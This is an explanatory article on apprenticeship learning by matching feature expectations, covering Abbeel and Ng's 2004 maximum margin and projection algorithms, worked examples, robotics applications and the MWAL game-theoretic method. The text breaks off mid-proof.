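# Apprenticeship learning by matching feature expectations

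## The problem: learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

In apprenticeship learning, a machine learning algorithm learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. One approach is feature matching. A designer lists measurable properties of a situation, called features, and assumes that the reward for being in that situation is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The algorithm then searches for behaviour that accumulates, on average, as much of each feature as the expert's does. This behaviour earns about as much reward as the expert's under any weights in the allowed range, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the true weights.

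Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method using the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they didn't believe they could state the exact weights. They reported that engineers often tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

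### A decision process with the reward missing

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The start state s₀ comes from a distribution D. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function R is given, but here it is missing, and Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without a reward function.

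A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary because these probabilities depend only on the current state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it. If each reward is at most 1, the value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

Each state s has a vector φ(s) of k features, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The reward is a linear function of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is a vector of k weights. The learner knows φ but not w. Abbeel and Ng also require ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, meaning that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The reward class is the set of rewards that satisfy such a constraint, and the learner must do as well as the expert under every reward in it.

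How restrictive the linearity assumption is depends on the choice of features. The features can depend on the action as well as the state without changing the argument. With one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, a designer can express any reward up to scale, but k then equals the number of state-action pairs.

The expert follows a policy π_E, which the learner observes only through m trajectories, each a sequence of states starting from a state drawn from D. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert tries to maximise the true reward but may fail, and their method does not require π_E to be optimal. The learner can compute or simulate what other policies would do, and it can call a planner, a subroutine that returns an optimal or near-optimal policy for any given reward.

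### Why k numbers are enough

The whole method rests on a short calculation. Take any policy π and write out its value:

value of π = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

= E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]

= w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

= w · μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third uses the linearity of expectation to move w outside, since w is the same on every trajectory. The last line names the remaining expectation μ(π). This vector holds the expected discounted total of each feature under π, and Abbeel and Ng call it the policy's feature expectations. μ_E denotes the expert's feature expectations.

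A policy's value is the dot product of w, which is unknown, and the feature expectations μ(π), which depend on the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w, even if they differ in other ways.

Exact equality is more than a learner can usually get, so the useful statement concerns near-equality. Suppose a policy π satisfies ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Then for every w in the class

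|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| = |w·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz: the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The performance gap, the expert's value minus the learner's under the true reward, is therefore at most ε, and the learner can verify this without knowing w. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a current textbook, gives the same argument under the looser condition ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The condition is meant to keep rewards below 1. It doesn't guarantee that, since equal weights of about 0.71 on two features that are both 1 give a reward of about 1.41, but the bound on the gap still holds.

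Conversely, a learner that falls short of the expert by at most ε under every reward with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 must match the expert's total for each feature to within ε. This is because the class includes both the reward that gives feature i a weight of 1 and all other features 0, and the reward that gives feature i a weight of −1 instead. The first prevents the learner's total for feature i from being more than ε below the expert's, and the second prevents it from being more than ε above. Knowing the signs of the weights would weaken this requirement.

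The learner has only demonstrations, so it estimates μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging these totals over the m trajectories. The true sum is infinite and real trajectories are finite, but discounting makes the missing tail small. Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory after log_γ(ε(1−γ)) steps, which changes each feature total by at most ε. For ε = 0.01, that means 8 steps when γ is 0.5 and 917 when γ is 0.99. Sampling noise is harder to deal with, because a noisy average may be a vector that no policy can produce.

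### Occupancy measures, mixed policies and the feature polytope

Which vectors can a policy produce? The answer is a geometric object that almost every algorithm in this literature works with, and the simplest route to it is to count visits. The occupancy measure of π assigns to each state-action pair (s, a) the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

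where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ). Some authors multiply them all by 1−γ so that they add up to 1, among them Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Feature expectations are a weighted sum of occupancies, μ(π) = Σ x(s, a) φ(s), so in the extreme case of one feature per state-action pair the two coincide.

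A table x of non-negative numbers, one per state-action pair, is an occupancy measure only if the discounted visits to each state equal its probability of being the start state plus γ times the discounted flow into it from all pairs. These linear equations, one per state, together with x ≥ 0, define a polytope, a flat-sided convex set in a space with one dimension per pair. Every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy.

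Mixed policies give a second way to reach points in such a body. A mixed policy draws one policy from a set at the start and follows it throughout. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂), by linearity of expectation. Because the draw happens only once, a driver who chooses the left or right lane by coin toss stays in it for the whole trip, whereas tossing the coin every second would make the driver weave. In 2008, Syed, Bowling and Schapire gave a way to convert a mixed policy into an ordinary stationary policy with the same feature expectations.

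*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) defines the feature polytope as the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing those points, and it is exactly the set of feature expectations that mixed policies can achieve. The polytope lies in k-dimensional space, where k is often small, and each coordinate is between 0 and 1/(1−γ). By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most k + 1 deterministic policies can achieve any point in the polytope.

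Listing the polytope's corners by enumerating deterministic policies is impractical, because |S| states and |A| actions give |A|^|S| policies. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves has 4^16,384. But a planner can efficiently find the point of the polytope farthest in a given direction w, because that point is the feature expectations of an optimal policy for the reward w · φ. Feature matching then means finding a point in the polytope close to μ_E by searching in one direction at a time.

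### A three-action example

An MDP small enough to solve by hand shows all of this. Let γ = 0.5 and k = 2. The process begins in a start state whose features are both zero. Three actions are available there, and each leads with certainty to its own state, which has no exit. The features of the three final states are

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 1)
- c = (0.2, 0.2)

An agent that takes action a collects nothing at step 0 and the vector a at every later step. Its discounted total is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) times a, and the series adds up to 1, so the feature expectations of "always a" are just (1, 0). The same goes for b and c. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c therefore has

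μ(π) = p_a (1, 0) + p_b (0, 1) + p_c (0.2, 0.2),

the average of the three vectors weighted by the action probabilities. Since the agent makes only one real choice, tossing the coin at the outset and tossing it in the start state come to the same thing, and the difference between mixed and stationary policies disappears.

The feature polytope is a triangle, with the total of the first feature on the horizontal axis and the total of the second on the vertical axis. Its corners are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1), and c, which is close to the origin and has equal totals of the two features. A policy that picks each action a third of the time lands at (0.4, 0.4), in the middle of the triangle. The origin is outside the triangle because every policy collects some of at least one feature.

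The first of our two example experts, the mixing expert, takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.4), a point on the long edge. No other action probabilities give that point, because any probability on c would move the policy off the edge. A learner that splits evenly between a and b lands at (0.5, 0.5). Its distance from the expert is about 0.14, so by Cauchy-Schwarz the reward gap is at most 0.14. Within the class ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the largest possible loss is only 0.1, which occurs, for example, under w = (1, 0), where the expert earns 0.6 and the learner 0.5. Under the textbook's wider class, the weights (0.71, −0.71) produce the full 0.14.

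The weak expert always takes c, so μ_E = (0.2, 0.2). If both features are desirable, with w = (0.5, 0.5), the weak expert does poorly, earning 0.2 while any blend of a and b earns 0.5. If both are undesirable, with w = (−0.5, −0.5), the weak expert earns −0.2, which is better than any other policy can do. A learner that matches μ_E will choose c in either case. This is safe when the signs of the weights are unknown, but it needlessly gives up reward when they are known to be positive.

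### What existed before 2004

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into two families, both of which predate feature matching. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. It has roots in Kalman's 1964 work on control, and Stuart Russell posed it as a machine learning problem in 1998.

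ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early success of cloning. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes training it in about five minutes while a person drove, with a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as the input and the person's steering direction as the label. It then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But the human driver kept to the middle of the road and never demonstrated how to get back to it, so Pomerleau had to create those examples by shifting and rotating each image in software. Also, a network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right swerved erratically when it drove the other way, because it had learned to steer by the ditch.

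Cloning works perfectly on the three-action example, where the learner counts the expert's choices in the start state and reproduces the 60/40 split. It has trouble in states the expert never visited, because a record of actions doesn't include their purpose. In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal tried an intermediate approach on a robot arm, rewarding the learner for staying near the demonstrated path. Abbeel and Ng objected that this cannot work on a highway, where the traffic is different every time.

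A reward, by contrast, carries over to new states. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ruling out the zero reward does not help much. A quarter of a century later, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, but the set still contains the constant reward, which is just as uninformative.

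Less obviously, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Over a whole trajectory the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this family of rewards. It also gives a result, tracing back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that this is essentially the only ambiguity when the expert randomises in a particular smooth way, favouring better actions without always taking the best. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For experts who randomise in this smooth way, they show that a different sort of data can resolve the ambiguity, such as demonstrations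 for the same reward under two discount factors.

A reward with weights w makes an expert optimal when no point of the triangle lies farther out than μ_E in the direction w. For the weak expert, at a corner, these weight vectors form a wedge in which both weights are zero or negative and neither is more than four times the size of the other. For the mixing expert, in the middle of an edge, only the direction perpendicular to that edge qualifies, so w = (t, t) with t ≥ 0. Apart from zero, the reward is now unique up to scale, which looks like a success for inverse reinforcement learning.

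To address degeneracy, Ng and Russell preferred a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. But under (0.5, 0.5), the mixing expert, "always a" and "always b" all earn 0.5, so no reward-based test can separate them. A planner given this reward may return "always b". If the expert was imperfect and the true weights were (1, 0), the expert earned 0.6 and the learner earns 0.

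Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by not trying to recover the right reward. Their two algorithms, maximum margin and projection, propose a reward in every round, but use it only to set the direction in feature space along which the planner optimizes. The guarantee depends solely on how close the feature expectations of the resulting mixture of policies are to μ_E.

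## The 2004 algorithms: maximum margin and projection

The two algorithms share a loop. Each keeps a list of policies, beginning with an arbitrary one, and repeats four steps:

1. Find a weight vector w under which the expert outperforms the learner's results so far. In the maximum margin method these are all the policies on the list, and in the projection method they are a single mixture of those policies.
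2. Stop if the expert's lead is no more than a tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, call the planner to get an optimal policy for the reward w · φ.
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations, exactly or by simulation, and add the policy to the list.

Abbeel and Ng describe the first step as inverse reinforcement learning, and it is the only step in which the two methods differ.

### Maximum margin

Write μ₀, …, μᵢ₋₁ for the feature expectations of the policies on the list at round i. The maximum margin method picks the weights that give the expert the largest possible lead over its closest rival:

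maximise t over w and t,

subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every j from 0 to i−1, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The number t is the margin. Without the limit on the length of w, doubling the weights would double the margin, so there would be no maximum. Ng and Russell solved a similar problem as a linear program in 2000, but this version is a quadratic program because the limit on the Euclidean length of w is not linear.

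A support vector machine (SVM), a standard tool for classification, solves the same problem. Given two groups of points, an SVM finds the flat boundary that separates them with the widest gap. Here one group contains only μ_E, with the label 1, and the other contains the feature expectations of the listed policies, with the label −1. Dividing the constraints by t and setting v = w/t gives v·(μ_E − μⱼ) ≥ 1 with ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1/t, so maximizing t means minimizing the length of v. This is the usual SVM problem up to a constant factor, and any off-the-shelf SVM solver can handle it.

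The largest margin equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the listed policies. For any w, a mixture's value is a weighted average of its components' values, so the expert's smallest lead over the listed policies is also its smallest lead over their mixtures. The best w is the unit vector that points from the nearest mixture to μ_E, and with this w the expert's smallest lead equals that distance. If some mixture matches μ_E exactly, the margin is 0 and no separating boundary exists.

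The mixing expert in the three-action example has μ_E = (0.6, 0.4), and the list starts with "always c" at (0.2, 0.2). Because c is the only policy on the list, w points from c to the expert. It equals (0.894, 0.447), and the margin is 0.447. Under this reward a earns 0.894, b earns 0.447 and c earns 0.268, so the planner returns a.

In round 2, the mixture of c and a nearest to μ_E is at (0.529, 0.118), and the margin falls to 0.291. The expert exceeds this mixture mostly in the second feature, so w = (0.243, 0.970) and the planner returns b. In round 3, mixtures of the three policies fill the triangle, which contains μ_E, so the margin is 0 and the method stops after two planner calls.

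The comparison has to include every earlier policy. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes the SVM as a classifier that separates the expert from all the learner's policies so far, and the planner as a search for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the expert. He warns that if the classifier is trained only against the latest policy, the two can cycle indefinitely. This happens with the mixing expert. With a alone in the comparison, the best weights point from (1, 0) towards (0.6, 0.4), which penalises the first feature and rewards the second, so the planner returns b. With b alone, the weights point the opposite way, and the planner returns a again.

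### Projection

The projection method does without the quadratic program. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of a running mixture, and sets w = μ_E − μ̄. The distance ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂ replaces the margin in the stopping test. When the planner returns a policy with feature expectations μ_new, the method projects μ_E onto the line through μ̄ and μ_new, and moves μ̄ to that point:

λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂²

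μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄)

Zahavy and colleagues, who identify the method as a case of the 1956 Frank-Wolfe algorithm, add a step that updates the mixture on each iteration. It multiplies the probability of every policy already in the mixture by 1 − λ and gives the new policy probability λ, so the mixture is ready whenever the loop stops. If μ_E is exact, λ always lies between 0 and 1, but a noisy estimate of μ_E can push λ outside that range, so they truncate it when that happens.

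For the mixing expert, starting from c at a distance of 0.447, the first four rounds are:

| Round | Weights w | Planner returns | λ | New μ̄ | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.400, 0.200) | a | 0.412 | (0.529, 0.118) | 0.291 |
| 2 | (0.071, 0.282) | b | 0.200 | (0.424, 0.294) | 0.206 |
| 3 | (0.176, 0.106) | a | 0.169 | (0.521, 0.245) | 0.175 |
| 4 | (0.079, 0.155) | b | 0.090 | (0.474, 0.313) | 0.154 |

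The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because matching the expert requires removing c from the mixture and each round only multiplies c's probability by 1 − λ. After four rounds, c still has 36%, against 40% for a and 24% for b. The planner keeps alternating between a and b, λ gets smaller, and it takes about 1,150 rounds to come within 0.01 of the expert. The list already contains a, b and c by the end of round 2, so one quadratic program over the mixing probabilities would find the expert's 60/40 split then.

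Progress is slow here because the expert randomises, which puts μ_E in the middle of an edge. For the weak expert, who always takes c, μ_E is at a corner, and the algorithm matches it exactly after two rounds. The algorithm starts from a, the planner returns b, and the projection lands halfway between them at (0.5, 0.5). The next weights are (−0.3, −0.3), the planner returns c, and λ equals 1.

### Choosing what to return

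Optimising only the last reward can produce a policy far from the expert. The last weights that the maximum margin method sent to the planner were (0.243, 0.970), and the optimal policy for them is "always b". Its distance from the expert is 0.849, the largest of any policy in the triangle. With the projection method, the policy would depend on when the loop stopped, since the weights favour a in one round and b in the next.

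When the margin is at most ε, the list is guaranteed to contain, for every w in the reward class, at least one policy that earns no less than the expert's value minus ε. The policy that meets this bound depends on w, which the algorithm isn't given. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably.

Alternatively, the algorithm can find the mixture closest to μ_E by solving a quadratic program over the mixing probabilities. This mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the performance gap is at most ε for every w in the class. The mixture needs at most k + 1 of the listed policies, however long the list is. A designer who prefers to choose by hand needs to examine only those policies, because a mixture's value is an average and so at least one of its components does as well as the mixture.

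The choice affects how good the result can be. Christiano's post argues that the method never outperforms the expert and reproduces every linearly measurable quirk of the demonstration, which is true of a mixture that matches μ_E exactly. But a designer who knows they care only about the first feature can pick policy a from the list and earn a reward of 1, where the expert earned 0.6.

In the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, once the margin is at most ε, the algorithm instead returns the last weights and the single listed policy that best matches the expert. This doesn't work for the mixing expert, because a small margin means that some mixture of policies is close to the expert, even if no single policy is. The margin is 0, but the closest single policy is c, the starting policy, at a distance of 0.447. Under w = (0.5, 0.5), c earns 0.2 and the expert earns 0.5.

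### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng proved that both methods stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where the O hides a constant factor. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor.

Place the origin at the current mixture μ̄. Let e be the vector from there to the expert and p the vector to the policy that the planner returns. The planner maximised the reward with weights e, and the expert's own point is in the feature polytope, so the new policy must score at least as well as the expert: p·e ≥ e·e. If θ is the angle between e and p, projecting onto the line through p leaves a distance of ‖e‖ sin θ. Since cos θ = p·e / (‖p‖‖e‖) ≥ ‖e‖/‖p‖,

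(new distance / old distance)² = 1 − cos²θ ≤ 1 − ‖e‖²/‖p‖².

The polytope fits inside a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1/(1−γ), so no two of its points are farther apart than the cube's diagonal, R = √k/(1−γ). While the distance is still above ε, the right-hand side is therefore less than 1 − ε²/R². Abbeel and Ng use slightly looser algebra and get R²/(R² + ε²), which is nearly the same when ε is much smaller than R. The distance starts at no more than R, so it falls to ε within about (2R²/ε²) · log(R/ε) rounds, which is the rate in the theorem. The maximum margin method does at least as well in each round because it takes the nearest point among all mixtures of the listed policies, including those on the line segment that the projection method searches.

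The lemma as printed in 2004 bounds the norms by k/(1−γ) instead of √k/(1−γ). This bound is correct but loose, and using it would put k² into the final rate. The proof of the theorem then uses √k without explaining the change. Ambainis and Lim (2025) re-proved the lemma with √k throughout in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*.

They also allowed for a planner whose policy falls short of optimal by up to ε_RL. Their iteration bound replaces the original's ε² with ε² − ε_RL. One step of their proof omits an error term that would weaken the bound, so the exact rate is doubtful, but the implied threshold, ε_RL < ε², is sound. While the distance exceeds ε, a planner error below ε² under the weights e still leaves p·e positive, so a small enough step towards the new policy brings the mixture closer to the expert. For ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01.

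The argument also requires μ_E to lie in the polytope. A noisy estimate may fall outside it, and a longer version of Abbeel and Ng's paper proves convergence to a small ball around the estimate in that case. A planner that cannot do what the expert does is a more serious problem. In an example from Christiano's post, the human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't learn to do. Stars then distinguish the human from every policy on the list, so the weights reward collecting them. The agent may score very few points while trying to collect stars, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

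### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent tried to move in one of four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, and each region had a feature that was 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, with a weight drawn at random. The expert followed an optimal policy, and γ was 0.99.

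When the learner knew μ_E exactly, the two methods converged at similar speeds over 40 runs. Projection was slightly faster, whereas it is slower with the mixing expert. Both methods needed far fewer rounds than the theorem's bound. For k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, which is a tenth of the largest possible total for one feature, the explicit form of the bound gives about 56,000 rounds, while the published plot covers about 30. The plot multiplies distances by 1−γ, so an ε of 10 becomes 0.1. Its vertical scale ends at 0.04, so the runs had apparently met this target from the start.

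The bound is loose partly because it uses the diagonal of the rescaled cube, which is 8. The agent is always in exactly one region, so the 64 rescaled totals add up to 1, and two such vectors can be at most √2 apart. Using √2 instead lowers the bound to about 1,060 rounds, still well above what the experiment needed.

In a second experiment they estimated μ_E from as few as one and as many as about 100,000 sampled trajectories, and compared feature matching with three simple imitators. The first copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region. One chose actions with the same frequencies as the expert in that region, and the other always took the expert's most common action there.

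Averaged over 20 grids, feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the imitators needed. The two region-based imitators never reached that level, because an optimal policy takes different actions in different parts of a region. Feature matching needed even fewer trajectories when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried a reward.

The comparison favored feature matching. The method's score was the value of the best policy on its list, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward. The planner also knew the grid's transition probabilities, which the imitators didn't use, and the features could express the true reward exactly. The experiment still shows how much a learner can gain from such knowledge when demonstrations are scarce.

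### Five driving styles

The second test was a highway simulator. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five indicate the car's lateral position and ten encode the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

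One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten per second. They ran the algorithm for 30 iterations per style and then chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. The table gives some of the feature expectations they reported, with the expert's figure first and the learned policy's second. The figures for the five lateral positions add up to 1, so each can be read as the share of driving time spent in that position.

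| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
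| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Abbeel and Ng reported that the learned driving resembled the demonstrated style in every case. They had no true reward to score it against, so they judged this by watching the simulator, supported by the feature expectations. The match is close for the middle-lane driver and much looser for the nasty one, whose learned version spends 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane and collides slightly more often than the human did. Loose matches are expected when a person picks a single policy by eye, because the guarantee of matching every feature to within ε applies to the mixture of policies.

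The weights behind the chosen policies mostly make sense, though the theory does not guarantee this. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one, and the nice driver's largest positive lane weight, 0.032, is on the right lane.

### From simulation to robots

The same group soon applied apprenticeship learning to real machines. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrated trajectories to infer how a robotic car's motion planner should weigh its different costs.

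Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, trained LittleDog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with 12 motorised joints, to cross rough terrain. Even an expert would struggle to specify the best footholds across a whole terrain. They therefore split the task into planning a path for the body and planning footsteps along it, with one set of reward weights for both. The expert drew a single body path across an easy training terrain and corrected 20 badly placed footsteps, which took about ten minutes.

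The program used the path demonstration in a loop much like the maximum margin method's. It solved for w, planned a path with w, added that path as a new constraint if it violated the required margin, and solved again. Unlike the 2004 version, it allowed violations of some constraints, with a penalty, so that imperfect advice would not make the problem unsolvable.

It also kept the final reward and used it to plan on terrain that the robot had not seen in training. The 2004 guarantee no longer applies, because it covers a mixture of policies in one decision process. But a mixture of paths across the training terrain would have been useless on other terrain, and here the footstep corrections also constrained the weights.

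LittleDog crossed a much harder test terrain in 35 seconds after training on both kinds of advice and in 46 seconds after training on footsteps alone. It fell over when it had trained on only the path demonstration or had no training. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning a footstep controller by hand, but none of those attempts did significantly better than the controller learned from ten minutes of advice.

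## 2007: apprenticeship learning as a game against an adversarial reward

If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the learner earns at most ε less than the expert, but also at most ε more. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), objected that a learner with this guarantee does almost as badly as a bad expert. This happens with the weak expert in the three-action example when both features are desirable.

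Syed and Schapire replaced matching with the goal of doing at least as well as the expert under every allowed reward, and better where possible. But the designer has to say in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

### The game and its value

In this game, the learner picks a mixed policy ψ, and an adversary picks a weight vector w whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The game is zero-sum, and the learner's payoff is its advantage over the expert, w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. The true w is unknown, so the adversary stands in for it, and a policy that does well against the worst w also does well under the true one. Features can now range from −1 to 1, so a designer can enter a bad feature, such as a count of crashes, with a minus sign.

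The game value is the largest advantage that the learner can guarantee:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

For a fixed ψ, the bracket is a weighted average of k differences, one per feature. The adversary minimizes it by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. So v* is the largest margin by which any policy can beat the expert on the feature where that policy compares worst.

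This would be of little use if v* could be negative. In the formula the learner commits first and the adversary responds, which seems to favour the adversary. But von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order makes no difference here, so

v* = min over w of max over ψ of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

In this version the learner knows w when it chooses a policy, so it faces an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy earns at least as much as the expert. The inner maximum is therefore at least 0 for every w, which means v* is at least 0. The same bound follows from the feature polytope, which contains μ_E, so some mixed policy matches the expert and has a payoff of exactly 0.

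The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. For the weak expert at (0.2, 0.2), the even mix of a and b reaches (0.5, 0.5), which gives v* = 0.3. No policy does better, because any policy's two totals add up to at most 1. For the mixing expert at (0.6, 0.4), any gain on one feature means at least as large a loss on the other, so v* = 0, and only the expert's 60/40 split achieves it.

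### The MWAL algorithm

The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is a linear program over its payoff matrix. Here the matrix has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, which is far too many columns, although a 2008 linear program gets around this by working with occupancy measures. Syed and Schapire used a method that Freund and Schapire (1996) had described in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. It stores one number per row and needs only a way to find the best column against any given weights, which is exactly what a planner does. They called the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning:

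1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations, choose a number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1 when T is large.
2. Set W(i) = 1 for every feature i.
3. At the start of each round, divide the W(i) by their sum to get w.
4. Call the planner with the reward w·φ, and compute the feature expectations μ of the policy it returns.
5. Give each feature the score x(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
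6. Multiply each W(i) by β to the power x(i), and begin the next round.
7. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each of the T policies probability 1/T.

The formula in step 5 only rescales the differences between the policy's feature totals and the expert's. Multiplying by 1−γ puts every feature total between −1 and 1, so the differences lie between −2 and 2 and the scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that the policy and the expert have the same total for that feature. Step 6 shrinks the weight most where the learner's total exceeds the expert's by the most, which shifts the next reward towards the features where the learner's total is lower than the expert's.

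For the weak expert, with T = 100 and β = 0.895, the weights start out equal, so a and b tie. If the planner returns a, the scores are 0.6 for the first feature and 0.475 for the second, and the weights become 0.4965 and 0.5035. That is enough for the planner to return b next. The scores for b are the reverse, so the weights become equal again. This repeats, so the planner returns a and b equally often, and the final mixture is half a and half b.

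With the mixing expert, policy a now scores 0.55 and 0.45, and b scores 0.425 and 0.575, so each b moves the weights one and a half times as far as each a. The weights stay balanced because the planner returns a three times for every two times it returns b, and the mixture is exactly 60% a and 40% b whenever T is a multiple of 5. Policy c, which slowed the projection method down, never enters MWAL's mixture because no allowed weights make it optimal.

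### Why the mixture is good enough

The proof has two parts, one about the weights and one about the planner.

Consider the sum of all the W(i). Each round multiplies it by the average of β^x(i) under the current w. Since β^x ≤ 1 − (1−β)x when x is between 0 and 1, this factor is at most 1 − (1−β)w·x, which is at most exp(−(1−β)w·x). The sum starts at k. After T rounds it is therefore at most k·exp(−(1−β)S), where S adds up w·x over all the rounds. It is also at least as large as any single W(i), which equals β to the power Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the total score of feature i. Taking logarithms gives

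S ≤ ( ln(1/β) · Sᵢ + ln k ) / (1−β).

With the β from step 1, and because Sᵢ is at most T, this simplifies to

S/T ≤ Sᵢ/T + Δ, where Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.

Δ bounds the regret, which is how much worse the adversary did with its changing weights than it would have done with the best fixed weights in hindsight. The bound goes to zero as T grows and holds whatever the opponent does, as *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) stresses.

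In each round t, the planner returns an optimal policy for w_t, so the payoff w_t·(μ_t − μ_E) equals the inner maximum in the second formula for v* at w = w_t. Since v* is the minimum of this maximum over all w, the payoff in each round is at least v*.

Now undo the rescaling, which multiplies the regret by 4/(1−γ). For any fixed w in the reward class,

w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) = average of w·(μ_t − μ_E)

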